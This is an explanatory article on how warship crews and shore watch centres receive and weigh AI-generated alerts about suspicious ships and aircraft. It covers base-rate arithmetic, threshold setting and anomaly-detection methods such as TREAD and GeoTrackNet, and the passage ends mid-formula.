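# AI alerts about suspicious ships and aircraft: how warship crews receive them and act on them

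## How a warship keeps watch and where automatic alerts fit

A warship at sea keeps a continuous watch on the ships, aircraft and submarines around it. Almost all of them are going about ordinary business, and the crew has to identify the few that are not in time to act. Navies have begun to add software that uses radar, camera, sonar and ship-tracking data to alert an operator when a ship or aircraft behaves unusually or looks threatening. Naval headquarters and coast guards use similar software ashore to watch shipping across whole seas. In both places the software only sends the alert, and the response depends on who reads it and how much time they have.

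### Contacts, tracks and sensors

A contact is anything a sensor detects outside the ship, such as a tanker, an airliner, a periscope or a flock of birds, even if nobody has identified it yet. A track is the record of one contact's position and movement over time.

The distinction goes back to the first shipboard radars. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *CIC Combat Information Center Yesterday Today* describes how the early radar officer stood over the set, called out each target's bearing, distance and time to the bridge, and marked them on a board propped on his knee. A mark for 270 degrees (due west), 40 miles, 20:12 gives only a position. If a second mark six minutes later puts the same contact on the same bearing at 37 nautical miles, the contact is closing at 30 knots. Because its bearing has not changed, it will meet the ship if neither of them alters course or speed. The two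 marks give the officer a track, which he can use to forecast where the contact will go. Computers now do this plotting for hundreds of contacts at once.

Several kinds of sensor feed the plot, and their gaps differ.

| Source | What the crew gets from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and bearing of ships and aircraft, by day or night | Name and purpose; anything behind land or below the horizon. Waves and rain return echoes too |
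| Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft or ship | A contact that does not reply may be hostile, civilian or faulty |
| Radio-emission receivers | Bearing of another vessel's or aircraft's radar or radio, and often the type of transmitter | Distance, unless receivers in two places take cross-bearings; any contact that keeps silent |
| Cameras, infrared sensors and lookouts | The contact's appearance: hull, people on deck, visible weapons | Anything far off or in fog |
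| Sonar | Submarines and torpedoes, through echoes or through the noise they make | Distance, when the crew only listens; detection range changes with the water |
| AIS | Identity, type, position, course and speed, as the other ship reports them | Ships that do not transmit, and the truth about ships that transmit falsely |

Crews learned early to combine these sources. Under the U.S. Navy's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*, from the Second World War, they were to use radio receivers where land hid a target from radar, and to have lookouts confirm what a radar contact was. Hunting submarines also requires combining sources. In the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* sheet on undersea warfare, one plot shows the ship's own track and sonar contacts alongside the assisting aircraft and anything they have found.

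AIS, the Automatic Identification System, differs from the rest because the contact itself supplies the information. In 2000, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the rule on which ships must carry it. IMO's *AIS transponders* summarises the rule as covering ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size. These ships must keep AIS on at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. Most small fishing boats and speedboats fall below those limits, so a missing AIS signal is much less significant for a ten-metre boat than for a tanker.

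### Who builds the picture and who may order action

All this information goes to the operations room, where the crew combines sensor data and directs the ship's weapons. The US Navy calls it the combat information center. The crew also tracks friendly aircraft from there. Shephard Media's *New carrier’s operations room ready for use* describes this on the British carrier HMS Prince of Wales.

An older sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* course divides the room's work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. Processing includes discarding nonessential information, and a contact discarded at this stage never reaches the officers who make decisions.

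Enlisted sailors do most of the early work. A radar operator detects, tracks and reports every surface contact, works out how close each one will pass, and warns of any risk of collision. Others handle aircraft tracks, identification, sonar and intercepted radio emissions. The duties in the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) also include interpreting the tactical situation and making recommendations to senior leaders. A watch officer supervises the sailors, evaluates the incoming information and sends the result to the bridge.

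When the ship expects trouble, a tactical action officer takes charge of the room. In *This is the TAO…* (Okerman, 2019), Commander Kristopher Meyer of the carrier USS John C. Stennis said the task was to "identify the unknown contacts and determine which of those can be threats". Officers on that ship typically took six to twelve months to move up from watch officer to this post.

Authority to act comes from the captain. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), the manual on how American ships organise their crews, the tactical action officer must tell the captain immediately of any potential combat threat, and directs weapons when the captain has authorised it. The training sheet describes these officers as usually holding that authority. Each captain decides how broad it is, and the U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a slide from a command course, lists this latitude among the things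 a captain's written orders should cover. Other navies divide the work in much the same way under other titles. On Singapore's frigates, a principal warfare officer brings the information together and helps the captain direct the fight, according to PIONEER, the defence ministry's magazine.

The officer of the deck, on the bridge, is in charge of the ship's safe operation. The captain may allow the tactical action officer to direct the officer of the deck's manoeuvres in a fight. If such a direction could put the ship in immediate danger, the U.S. Navy requires the officer of the deck to decline it and tell the captain at once. The rule is older than any AI alert, but it shows how a check can work on a ship, by giving a named person the duty to refuse and someone to report the refusal to.

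The number of these people at their posts depends on the ship's readiness. In ordinary peacetime cruising, which American crews call Condition IV, no weapon has a crew standing by, and the watch officer runs the operations room. In Condition III, used in wartime or heightened tension, crews man some weapons for long periods. In Condition I, or general quarters, they man every station. The same alert may therefore reach a watch officer late at night with nobody at the guns, or a tactical action officer who already has permission to fire.

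### One contact, from detection to action

If a small boat leaves a fishing fleet at dusk and heads towards a frigate in a busy strait, the first sign of it is a faint radar echo among the echoes from waves. An operator may mark the echo by hand, or the radar's software may mark it automatically if it stands out from its surroundings. This is the first step where software can be used, and navies have used it here for decades.

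The next step is tracking, in which software links the echo to later ones and calculates the boat's course, speed and closest point of approach, the shortest distance at which it will pass if neither vessel changes course. Tracking errors affect later stages. If two boats cross and the software swaps their tracks, the record shows a sharp turn that neither boat made, and a later program may flag that turn as suspicious.

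The crew then has to classify the contact, that is, work out what it is. The boat sends no AIS signal, and an infrared camera shows an open hull with four people in it. Image-recognition software can label the boat "small craft" faster than a sailor can, but the label doesn't show what the four people want.

A program then scores the track, perhaps because the boat has left the fleet's usual ground or is heading for the frigate. If the score passes the alert threshold, a message appears on an operator's screen. The US Navy is buying the Intelligent Perception System for five destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). The system covers all four steps so far, from detection to alert.

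The operator is responsible for checking the alert and can look at the raw radar picture, ask a lookout, or see whether other boats from the fleet are moving the same way. A crew can catch a mistaken alert with little effort at this step, but it is also the easiest step to skip because the message already contains an answer of sorts.

If the operator is still uneasy, the report goes to the watch officer, then to the tactical action officer and the captain. They can make a radio call, send a helicopter for a closer look, send a boarding party or use a weapon. The consequences of a mistake range from a minute wasted on a needless radio call to a shot at a fishing boat that cannot be undone. Software can also help at this stage. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* announced a trial in 2021 in which one program, STARTLE, alerted sailors watching for air threats,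 and another, SYCOIEA, identified the nearest threat and how best to deal with it. If the decision is to fire, a weapons coordinator on an American ship passes the order to the gun or missile team, by voice or electronically.

The later software is used in this sequence, the fewer people review its output before a weapon is fired. An early alert changes what a sailor looks at next, but a recommendation to engage arrives when the crew should already have finished checking.

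### How much time there is

A contact's speed determines how much of that sequence the crew has time for. In the air picture (all the aircraft and missiles around the ship), the hardest case is a missile flying just above the waves. With a radar antenna 25 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 30 kilometres away. At twice the speed of sound, it then arrives in about 44 seconds. An airliner heading straight for the ship at 450 knots from 100 nautical miles away takes 13 minutes to reach it, though the crew may spend several of those minutes on unanswered radio calls.

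Crews usually have minutes to respond to a threat on the surface. A speedboat approaching at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile a minute, so a crew that notices it at five nautical miles has ten minutes. That is enough time for a radio call and a good look through a camera, and perhaps to send a helicopter if one is ready on deck. Response times vary more underwater, where a crew can spend hours on a faint sonar contact but has minutes at most to react to a torpedo.

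Shore staff who watch over sea lanes and undersea cables have hours to respond to a suspicious ship. A cargo ship making 12 knots, 60 miles from a cable, needs five hours to reach it, and in that time the staff can telephone the owner, request a satellite image or send a patrol aircraft. But with more than a million ships tracked worldwide, picking out suspicious behaviour by hand is impractical, as *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) notes. Software for this work uses AIS, radar and satellite images, the sources that *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) lists. One example of shore-based watch is Nordic Warden, which a British-led group of northern European states uses to monitor shipping near undersea cables. If the shore staff send a warship to investigate, its crew will have only minutes to act.

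The time available affects how much is left to a person. Some systems act only once a human approves, which writers on autonomous weapons often call having a human "in the loop". Others act unless a human stops them, and the human is then "on the loop". The difference matters when the operator is busy, unsure or looking at another screen, because the ship will then fire unless its system needs approval. Phalanx, a gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, has an automatic mode that fires unless stopped, because 44 seconds leaves the crew little time for discussion. An alert by itself triggers no action, but when an operator approves one within a few seconds, on the strength of the alert alone, that approval may amount to little more than a chance to stop.

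### An anomaly is not a threat

Much of the alerting software measures how unusual a contact's behaviour is, not how dangerous the contact is. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (Zardoua, 2022) describes an anomaly in surveillance as abnormal behaviour, which appears as unusual patterns in the data. What counts as unusual depends on the kind of contact and the place. Circling for hours is normal for a trawler that is fishing, but a container ship doing so in the same water probably has a problem. A threat is a contact with both the intent and the ability to do harm, and no sensor measures intent.

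A fishing boat off its usual route is an anomaly, but it is almost never a threat. The skipper may be following the fish or avoiding bad weather. An attacker can avoid looking anomalous by flying along an airliner's normal path at an airliner's height and speed.

A ship's AIS signal can be lost for several reasons. *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data* (2020) treats a ship as anomalous when it misses more than a set number of messages in a row. It has a separate category for power failure, to help distinguish a deliberate switch-off from a signal lost to weak reception. Even a deliberate switch-off may be innocent, since a captain may be hiding from pirates. In 2004 the IMO condemned the open publication of AIS data, saying it could endanger ships.

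This gap affects how one counts errors. A false alarm is an alert about a contact that turns out to be of no concern, and a miss is a contact of concern that the system does not flag. The wandering fishing boat therefore produces a false alarm even though the software was right that it was unusual, and the disguised attacker is a miss even though there was nothing unusual to find. Measuring what is normal more accurately will not prevent either error. Lowering the alert threshold catches some of the misses but causes more false alarms.

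Operators can make errors in responding to alerts. Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or overlooking what the machine did not flag. An operator can do both on the same watch, dismissing the fortieth alert about a trawler and overlooking an aircraft that triggered no alert. The share of a system's alerts that are correct, called its predictive value, can be very small when real threats are rare.

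## Why most alerts about rare threats are false

When nearly every contact is harmless, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. This is a matter of arithmetic, so it applies to any alerting software, however advanced. Engineers and psychologists analyse the problem with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence that was first used for electronic signals. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to cancer screening, airport luggage and cracked aircraft wings, and lists "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" among the questions it suits.

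### Overlapping scores

Suppose a program gives every contact a score from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks. Contacts of concern tend to score high and harmless ones low, but the two groups overlap. A fishing boat may score 70 because it leaves its fleet and heads towards a frigate, though its skipper is only going home, while an attacker who keeps to a ferry route may score 30. Swets and colleagues give a simplified example from medicine, in which eye pressure readings run from 0 to 40 in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Scurich (2022), writing about algorithms that screen air passengers, notes that some overlap remains however accurate the algorithm is.

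Scores vary by degree, but the program either issues an alert or doesn't, so someone has to choose the threshold score for an alert, as Swets explained in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992). The hit rate is the share of contacts of concern that the program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In a breast-cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer. A lenient one finds 95 but wrongly flags 50.

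Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under it is a common measure of accuracy. An area of 0.75 means that, given one contact of concern and one harmless contact, the detector would score the contact of concern higher 75% of the time. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The area does not depend on how rare contacts of concern are, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a crew cannot work out from it what share of its alerts will be correct.

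### From base rate to predictive value

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that the program flags 5% of harmless contacts. It does not mean that 5% of its alerts are false. Swets and colleagues describe confusion between these two kinds of probability as widespread. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the figure that an operator needs:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

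The numerator is the share of all contacts that are both of concern and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the program flags for any reason.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not taken from a real system. Of 5,000 contacts, 5 are of concern, a base rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 95% of those 5 and 5% of the other 4,995. On average, that produces 4.75 true alerts and about 250 false ones, so the predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 1.9%. If each alert takes three minutes to check, checking them all will take the crew nearly 13 hours.

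This is a good detector by the usual measures. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the area under its ROC curve is 0.99. The percentage of correct decisions is even more misleading, because the detector classifies 95% of contacts correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% correctly.

Improving the hit rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all five contacts of concern, predictive value would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave about five false alerts, raise predictive value to about 49% and reduce checking time to half an hour. The base rate also has a large effect. If 50 of the 5,000 contacts were of concern, the original detector would have a predictive value of 16%.

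Engineers had built car collision alarms with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true. Bombs in luggage are rarer still. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for an explosives detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the same as in the example here. It would have produced 5 million false alarms for each real bomb, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

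### What a second check adds

The operator who checks each alert acts as a second detector. Suppose the operator passes on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. About 4.3 true alerts and 12.5 false ones remain, so predictive value rises from 1.9% to about 26%. But the operator also rejects some real threats, so expected misses rise from 0.25 to 0.73.

Even when two good checks both indicate a rare threat, they can be wrong most of the time. Swets and colleagues report a 1991 calculation about HIV testing at a company where 0.3% of employees had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

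The gain is easier to follow in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a contact is of concern are 1 to 999. A contact of concern is 19 times as likely to trigger an alert as a harmless one (95% against 5%), so an alert raises the odds to 19 to 999. The operator is 18 times as likely to confirm an alert about a contact of concern as one about a harmless contact (90% against 5%), so confirmation raises the odds to 342 to 999, a probability of about 26%. The second multiplication is valid only if the operator's mistakes are independent of the detector's.

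On a ship, the error that caused a false alert will often mislead the operator too. If tracking software has swapped the tracks of two crossing boats, an operator who checks the alert on the same plot will see the same false turn. Suppose one false alert in five has a cause like this, and the operator accepts all of these but still rejects 95% of the rest. The operator then accepts about 60 false alerts, and predictive value falls from 26% to about 7%.

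Deferring to the software has nearly the same effect. If an operator approves one alert in five without looking and checks the others as carefully as before, the predictive value is also about 7%. If the operator approves every alert, it stays at 1.9%, even though the ship's procedures still include two checks. The operator's check helps most when it uses information the software did not, such as a lookout's report or a radio call to the contact.

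### Where to set the threshold

A low predictive value does not prove that the threshold is wrong. That depends on the cost of each kind of error. Take a contact with a given score, and let p be the probability that it is of concern. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

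p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the contact is of concern, given its score. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the score was known multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often contacts of concern get that score than harmless ones do. Rearranging gives the rule for the threshold:

flag when likelihood ratio > benign odds × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

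The benign odds are the number of harmless contacts for each one of concern, here 999. Swets and colleagues give a fuller formula, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The version here sets those benefits to zero.

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 999 ÷ 1,000, or about 1, so the program should flag any contact whose score is more typical of contacts of concern than of harmless ones. With bell-shaped scores, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of exactly 1. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, this detector's expected harm is about 500 units, half from false alarms and half from misses. With no alerts, the expected harm would be 5,000 units.

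The table shows how the best setting for that same detector changes with the cost of a miss. These figures are illustrative too.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed for an alert | Contacts of concern flagged, out of 5 | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.0 | 6 | 34% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 | 48 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.75 | 250 | 1.9% |

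Raising the threshold on this detector could also bring its predictive value to the improved detector's 49%, but the hit rate would fall from 95% to about 50%. To keep the hit rate at 95%, the navy needs better data or a better model, so that the two groups of scores overlap less.

How bad a false alarm is depends on what the crew does next. If they only look at a camera for three minutes, a missed threat could plausibly be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If they shoot at what may be a fishing boat, the two errors are much closer in seriousness. If the errors are equally bad, the crew should act only when the contact is more likely than not to be of concern. Swets and colleagues note that one score can have several thresholds, each for a different action. A ship could use a low threshold for taking a closer look, a higher one for sending a helicopter and a far higher one for using a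 weapon.

The best threshold also changes with the place. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, the best threshold would move from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to about 1. A warship that sails from open ocean into a strait where small boats have attacked shipping also needs a different threshold, so a factory setting cannot suit both places.

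Buyers can make the problem worse. In 2000, Swets and colleagues found that purchasers of cockpit warning systems still commonly demanded a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers went along with this. A navy that writes its contract the same way may get a system that meets the specification by flagging almost everything.

### When false alarms affect the next alert

The threshold formula applies the same penalty to every false alarm and leaves out any effect on later decisions. False alarms probably do affect crews' later decisions, because crews may develop alert fatigue. Laboratory experiments have measured the effects of this fatigue.

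The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose 250 false alerts make the operator less willing to believe the next one, so he or she passes on only 50% of true alerts instead of 90%. That adds 1.9 expected misses. At 1,000 units each, these misses count for 1,900 units, more than seven times the 250 units the formula counted for the false alerts themselves.

Long before navies bought AI, aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, according to Swets and colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. The detector in the example here gives about one true alert in 54.

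Operators can also discount an alert too much. Some programs show a probability that already accounts for the base rate, so an operator who sees "20%" and lowers it further because threats are rare has counted the rarity twice. Swets and colleagues warn decision makers against this. A ship's display therefore needs to show whether its number is a probability or just a score for unusual behaviour.

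Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the human operator as two detectors in series, both working from noisy information that partly overlaps. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not best for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

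Limited time is enough to make a stricter alarm more useful. Suppose the crew has only four hours to check alerts, enough for 80 of them. At the setting that suits a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, the detector produces about 255 alerts. If the operator checks them in the order they arrive, the first 80 will include about 1.5 true ones. At the stricter setting for a ratio of 100 to 1, the detector produces only about 52 alerts, including about 4.1 true ones, and the operator can check them all in under three hours. The stricter setting is worse when the detector is judged by itself, but it lets the operator find more than twice as many real threats in the time available.

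*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* gives a stronger reading of Sorkin and Woods, saying they showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This seems to conflict with the result that 250 false alerts can be worth having because the two rest on different assumptions. The cost formula assumes that someone will check every alert properly. A shore centre with several analysts and hours to respond may nearly meet that assumption, but a watch officer in a frigate's operations room, who has other duties and only minutes for each contact, probably won't. A shipboard alarm will therefore often need a stricter threshold than the formula suggests.

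### Base rates and human behaviour

All of these calculations need a base rate, and a navy has no simple way to find one. Crews investigate mainly the contacts that already look suspicious, so they learn about false alarms much more often than misses. If a smuggler or a scout passes unnoticed, it is recorded as harmless. Swets and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors confirm diagnoses by surgery or autopsy mostly in patients who tested positive. For the rest, they rely on years without symptoms as evidence that the patient was healthy. Swets and colleagues also warn that the test being assessed must not help to decide the right answer. If a navy labels contacts harmless because its software raised no alert, the software will look more accurate than it is.

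Some contacts would be hard to classify even with a complete record. Signal detection theory treats every event as either signal or noise, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. But a fishing boat whose crew films a frigate and sells the pictures may be of concern even though it is not attacking. Two navies, or two officers on the same ship, could classify that boat differently and get different base rates from the same day at sea.

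How bad a false alarm is compared with a missed threat is also a matter of judgement. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital may detain to prevent the release of one violent patient. They argue that any threshold implies an answer, and that stating the answer openly lets others criticise and improve it. The same argument applies to an alert threshold on a warship, which implies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one threat, whether a captain or a contractor chose it.

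The operator's rates of 90% and 5% are just as uncertain, and they may differ greatly from person to person. Swets and colleagues describe a 1970s study in which the US Air Force took the same 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Of the technicians, 121 used ultrasound and 133 used eddy currents, which are electric currents in the metal that flaws disturb. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy also varied greatly between bases, from an ROC area of about 0.95 down to 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

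## How software decides that a ship or aircraft is behaving unusually

The score that determines whether a contact triggers an alert can come from a written rule, statistics on past traffic or a neural network, which is a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Most published designs for detecting unusual ship behaviour use AIS tracks, which are plentiful. Confirmed cases of smuggling or sabotage are scarce, so these designs usually learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Air-defence software mostly scores how dangerous an aircraft could be to the ship, regardless of how common its behaviour is.

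The software's design affects which innocent contacts cause false alarms and how much the screen can show an operator about the reason for an alert.

### Five types of anomaly

Reviews of AIS research commonly sort anomalies into five types.

| Type | Example | What the software needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Route deviation | A tanker leaves the lane that other tankers use | A map of past routes |
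| Unexpected AIS activity | A ship's signal stops, or its position jumps 20 miles | The normal reporting interval, local reception and the limits of how ships can move |
| Unexpected port arrival | A cargo ship calls at a port it has never used | The ship's history and declared destination |
| Close approach | Two ships meet at sea and drift side by side | Both ships' tracks at the same moment |
| Zone entry | A trawler enters a closed area | A chart of the zones |

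Each type can have an innocent cause. For example, two ships may drift side by side because one has a broken engine. Some behaviour does not fit the list well. A ship that loiters over an undersea cable, for instance, has not entered a forbidden zone unless somebody has drawn one around the cable.

### Expert rules

An expert rule is a condition that a specialist writes in advance. To protect a cable, a watch centre might set an alert for any ship that stays within one nautical mile of it for 30 minutes, at under 5 knots, and changes course by more than 60 degrees at least four times. (These numbers are illustrative.) The software needs a chart of the cable and the ship's positions, speeds and courses. It checks the conditions whenever a new report arrives and raises an alert when all of them are met.

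Rules are the easiest design to explain to an operator, because the screen can list the conditions that the ship met. But they catch only what the specialist thought of. A ship dragging its anchor straight across the cable at 8 knots would not trigger this rule. The rule would also raise a false alarm for a trawler working near the cable, which would meet every condition. Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) point out in *GeoTrackNet* that listing every abnormal behaviour is hard, and that "fast" and "slow" are relative terms.

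Software can flag a ship when its AIS signal has been missing for a set time, but the right time limit depends on reception. Large ships report every few seconds when moving fast and every three minutes at anchor, so a coastal station that receives nothing from a nearby tanker for 20 minutes has missed at least several messages. Far from shore, satellites collect the signals, and ships pass in and out of their coverage. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) describes gaps of several minutes to many hours. A 20-minute limit that works near a port would therefore flag a large share of ships in mid-ocean.

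Other rules check whether a reported movement is physically possible. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of falsified satellite-navigation positions, predicts where each ship should be if it holds its speed and heading, and counts a violation when the reported position is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted one. A ship making 12 knots needs over 13 minutes to cover that distance, so a 5-kilometre jump between reports one minute apart cannot be real movement. An operator who sees the alert knows the position is wrong, but still has to find out whether the crew falsified it or somebody is interfering with satellite navigation across the area.

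### Learned routes

Software can also work out where ships normally go from their past positions. *An Alternative Metric for Detecting Anomalous Ship Behavior* (2020) outlines the simplest version of this method, which groups past AIS positions into clusters and treats a new position as unusual if it is far from all of them.

*Vessel Pattern Knowledge Discovery from AIS Data* (Pallotta, Vespe and Bryan, 2013) describes a fuller system, TREAD (Traffic Route Extraction and Anomaly Detection), built at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy. TREAD uses raw AIS messages to record where each ship enters the area, stops and leaves. A clustering method called DBSCAN then forms a cluster wherever enough of these points lie close together, and sets isolated points aside as noise. The clusters correspond to ports, offshore platforms and the places where traffic crosses the edge of the map. All the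 tracks from one cluster to another make up a route.

TREAD next removes stray points from each route and uses kernel density estimation to estimate how densely traffic fills it. This method places a small, smooth hump on every past position and adds the humps together, so the total is high in the middle of a busy lane and falls towards its edges. When a new ship appears, the software looks for a route that fits its movement, then compares the ship with past traffic on that route over a sliding time window. Unlikely behaviour triggers an alert. Because TREAD also learns travel times and daily patterns, engineers could use it to flag a ferry that follows its usual path at an unusual hour, such as three in the morning.

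These alerts are fairly easy to picture because a display can draw the lane and show that the ship is four miles north of it, or six knots slower than the others. That helps the operator check the measurement, but the ship may have a good reason for its position or speed. Nguyen and colleagues show a ship that TREAD flagged for travelling at 19 to 20 knots on a route where others travelled at 10 to 18, though nothing else about it seemed suspicious.

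The larger problem is traffic that follows no learned route. Pallotta and colleagues could fit up to 95% of AIS messages in the Strait of Gibraltar to learned routes, but only 70% in the northern Adriatic and 40% in the Indian Ocean, where ships have more room and satellites receive their signals less often. Off western France, Nguyen and colleagues found that 13% of cargo-ship and tanker tracks matched no route. A navy can flag all such ships or leave them unwatched. If 13% of 5,000 contacts fit no route, flagging them all would produce 650 alerts, in addition to any for ships that strayed from a known route.

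Routes also change. Pallotta and colleagues' maps of the Indian Ocean show ships spreading out near Somalia to avoid pirates. TREAD adapts by adding a new route once enough ships have used it. This suits honest traffic, but smugglers who take the same odd path often enough can cause TREAD to treat it as normal.

### Statistical tests

A statistical test starts from a model of how much a normal ship varies, then measures how surprising the new observations would be if the ship were normal. One widely used model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, describes a quantity that random pushes disturb but that keeps drifting back to a usual value. For a merchant ship the quantity is velocity. Wind and small manoeuvres alter it, and the crew or autopilot brings it back. In each short time step:

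change in velocity = γ × (usual velocity − current velocity) × time step + random push

The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly the model assumes a ship will return to normal. If a ship that usually travels at 14 knots has slowed to 10, and γ is 0.5 per hour, the model predicts a speed of about 12.5 knots two hours later.

Soldi and colleagues describe a version in which the usual velocity changes only at waypoints, the places where ships regularly turn, stop or change speed. Software finds these by testing each past track for a lasting change in velocity. In one example, 19,009 tracks yielded 162,662 waypoints. Clustering reduced these to 2,286 groups, and merging and pruning left a network of 99 points joined by 401 links.

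The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model is particularly useful when a ship disappears and comes back. If random pushes accumulated uncorrected, the variance, or spread, of the predicted position would grow with the cube of time. Under this model it eventually grows only in proportion to time, so the software can still make a useful prediction after several hours. Suppose a ship goes silent for three hours and reappears 15 miles from its predicted position, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 miles in each direction. A ship behaving normally would be at least that far off about 1% of the time. The software can show the operator the expected position, the actual position and the probability of such a difference, but not where the ship went in between.

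Conformal detection does not need a model of ship movement. It takes any score for oddness, such as distance from the nearest lane, and ranks a new track against n tracks that the navy accepts as normal. If k of them are at least as odd as the new one, then

p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

The software raises an alert when p falls below a chosen limit, ε (epsilon). Suppose a navy has 999 normal tracks and 5 of them are at least as odd as the new one. Then p is 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%, and the new track triggers an alert if ε is 1%. A 1% limit requires at least 100 normal tracks, because p cannot fall below 1% with fewer.

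The method is attractive because it guarantees that, on average, it will flag no more than a share ε of normal tracks, even if the score is crude. If ε is 1%, the software will raise at most about 50 false alerts each time it scores 5,000 normal contacts. If it scores them every ten minutes, it will do so 24 times in a four-hour watch and could raise up to 1,200 false alerts, although many would concern the same few ships.

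The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new normal track and the old ones are so alike in origin that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when summer fishing tracks are compared with winter ones, or Red Sea traffic with English Channel traffic. The false-alarm rate can then be far above 1%, without any indication on the screen.

The guarantee also does not limit how many real threats the software misses. With ε set to 1%, random scores would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 1% of real threats. Scores as good as those of the detector in the earlier example would catch about four of the five contacts of concern.

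An operator can report exactly what p measures, for example that only 0.6% of normal tracks look at least this odd. Among 5,000 normal contacts, that is about 30, so the ship is still very probably harmless. The 0.6% is easy to misread as the chance that the ship is harmless.

### Neural networks that predict or rebuild tracks

Neural networks can learn patterns too irregular for a map of lanes. Nguyen and colleagues trained GeoTrackNet on the tracks of cargo ships, tankers and other vessels around Ushant, an island off western Brittany. Every ten minutes along a track, the network takes the ship's latitude, longitude, speed and course, and estimates how probable each possible next report is, given the ship's movements so far.

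GeoTrackNet sorts these values into bins of about one kilometre, one knot and five degrees instead of treating them as continuous numbers. Nguyen and colleagues explain why with the example of a fork in a shipping lane. If half the ships turn left and half turn right, a model that fits one bell curve to their positions will centre it straight ahead, where no ship goes. The model would then rate a ship that did go straight on as more normal than any other. With bins, the network can give high probability to both branches and almost none to the space between them.

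A low probability does not always mean odd behaviour. In waters with little traffic or complicated traffic, the network predicts every ship badly. GeoTrackNet therefore divides the sea into cells and counts a report as improbable only if its probability is in the lowest 10% for that cell. One report in ten would qualify by chance, so the program looks for stretches of track with too many of them. It calculates the expected number of false alarms:

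expected false alarms = number of possible stretches × probability that at least k of n reports are improbable by chance

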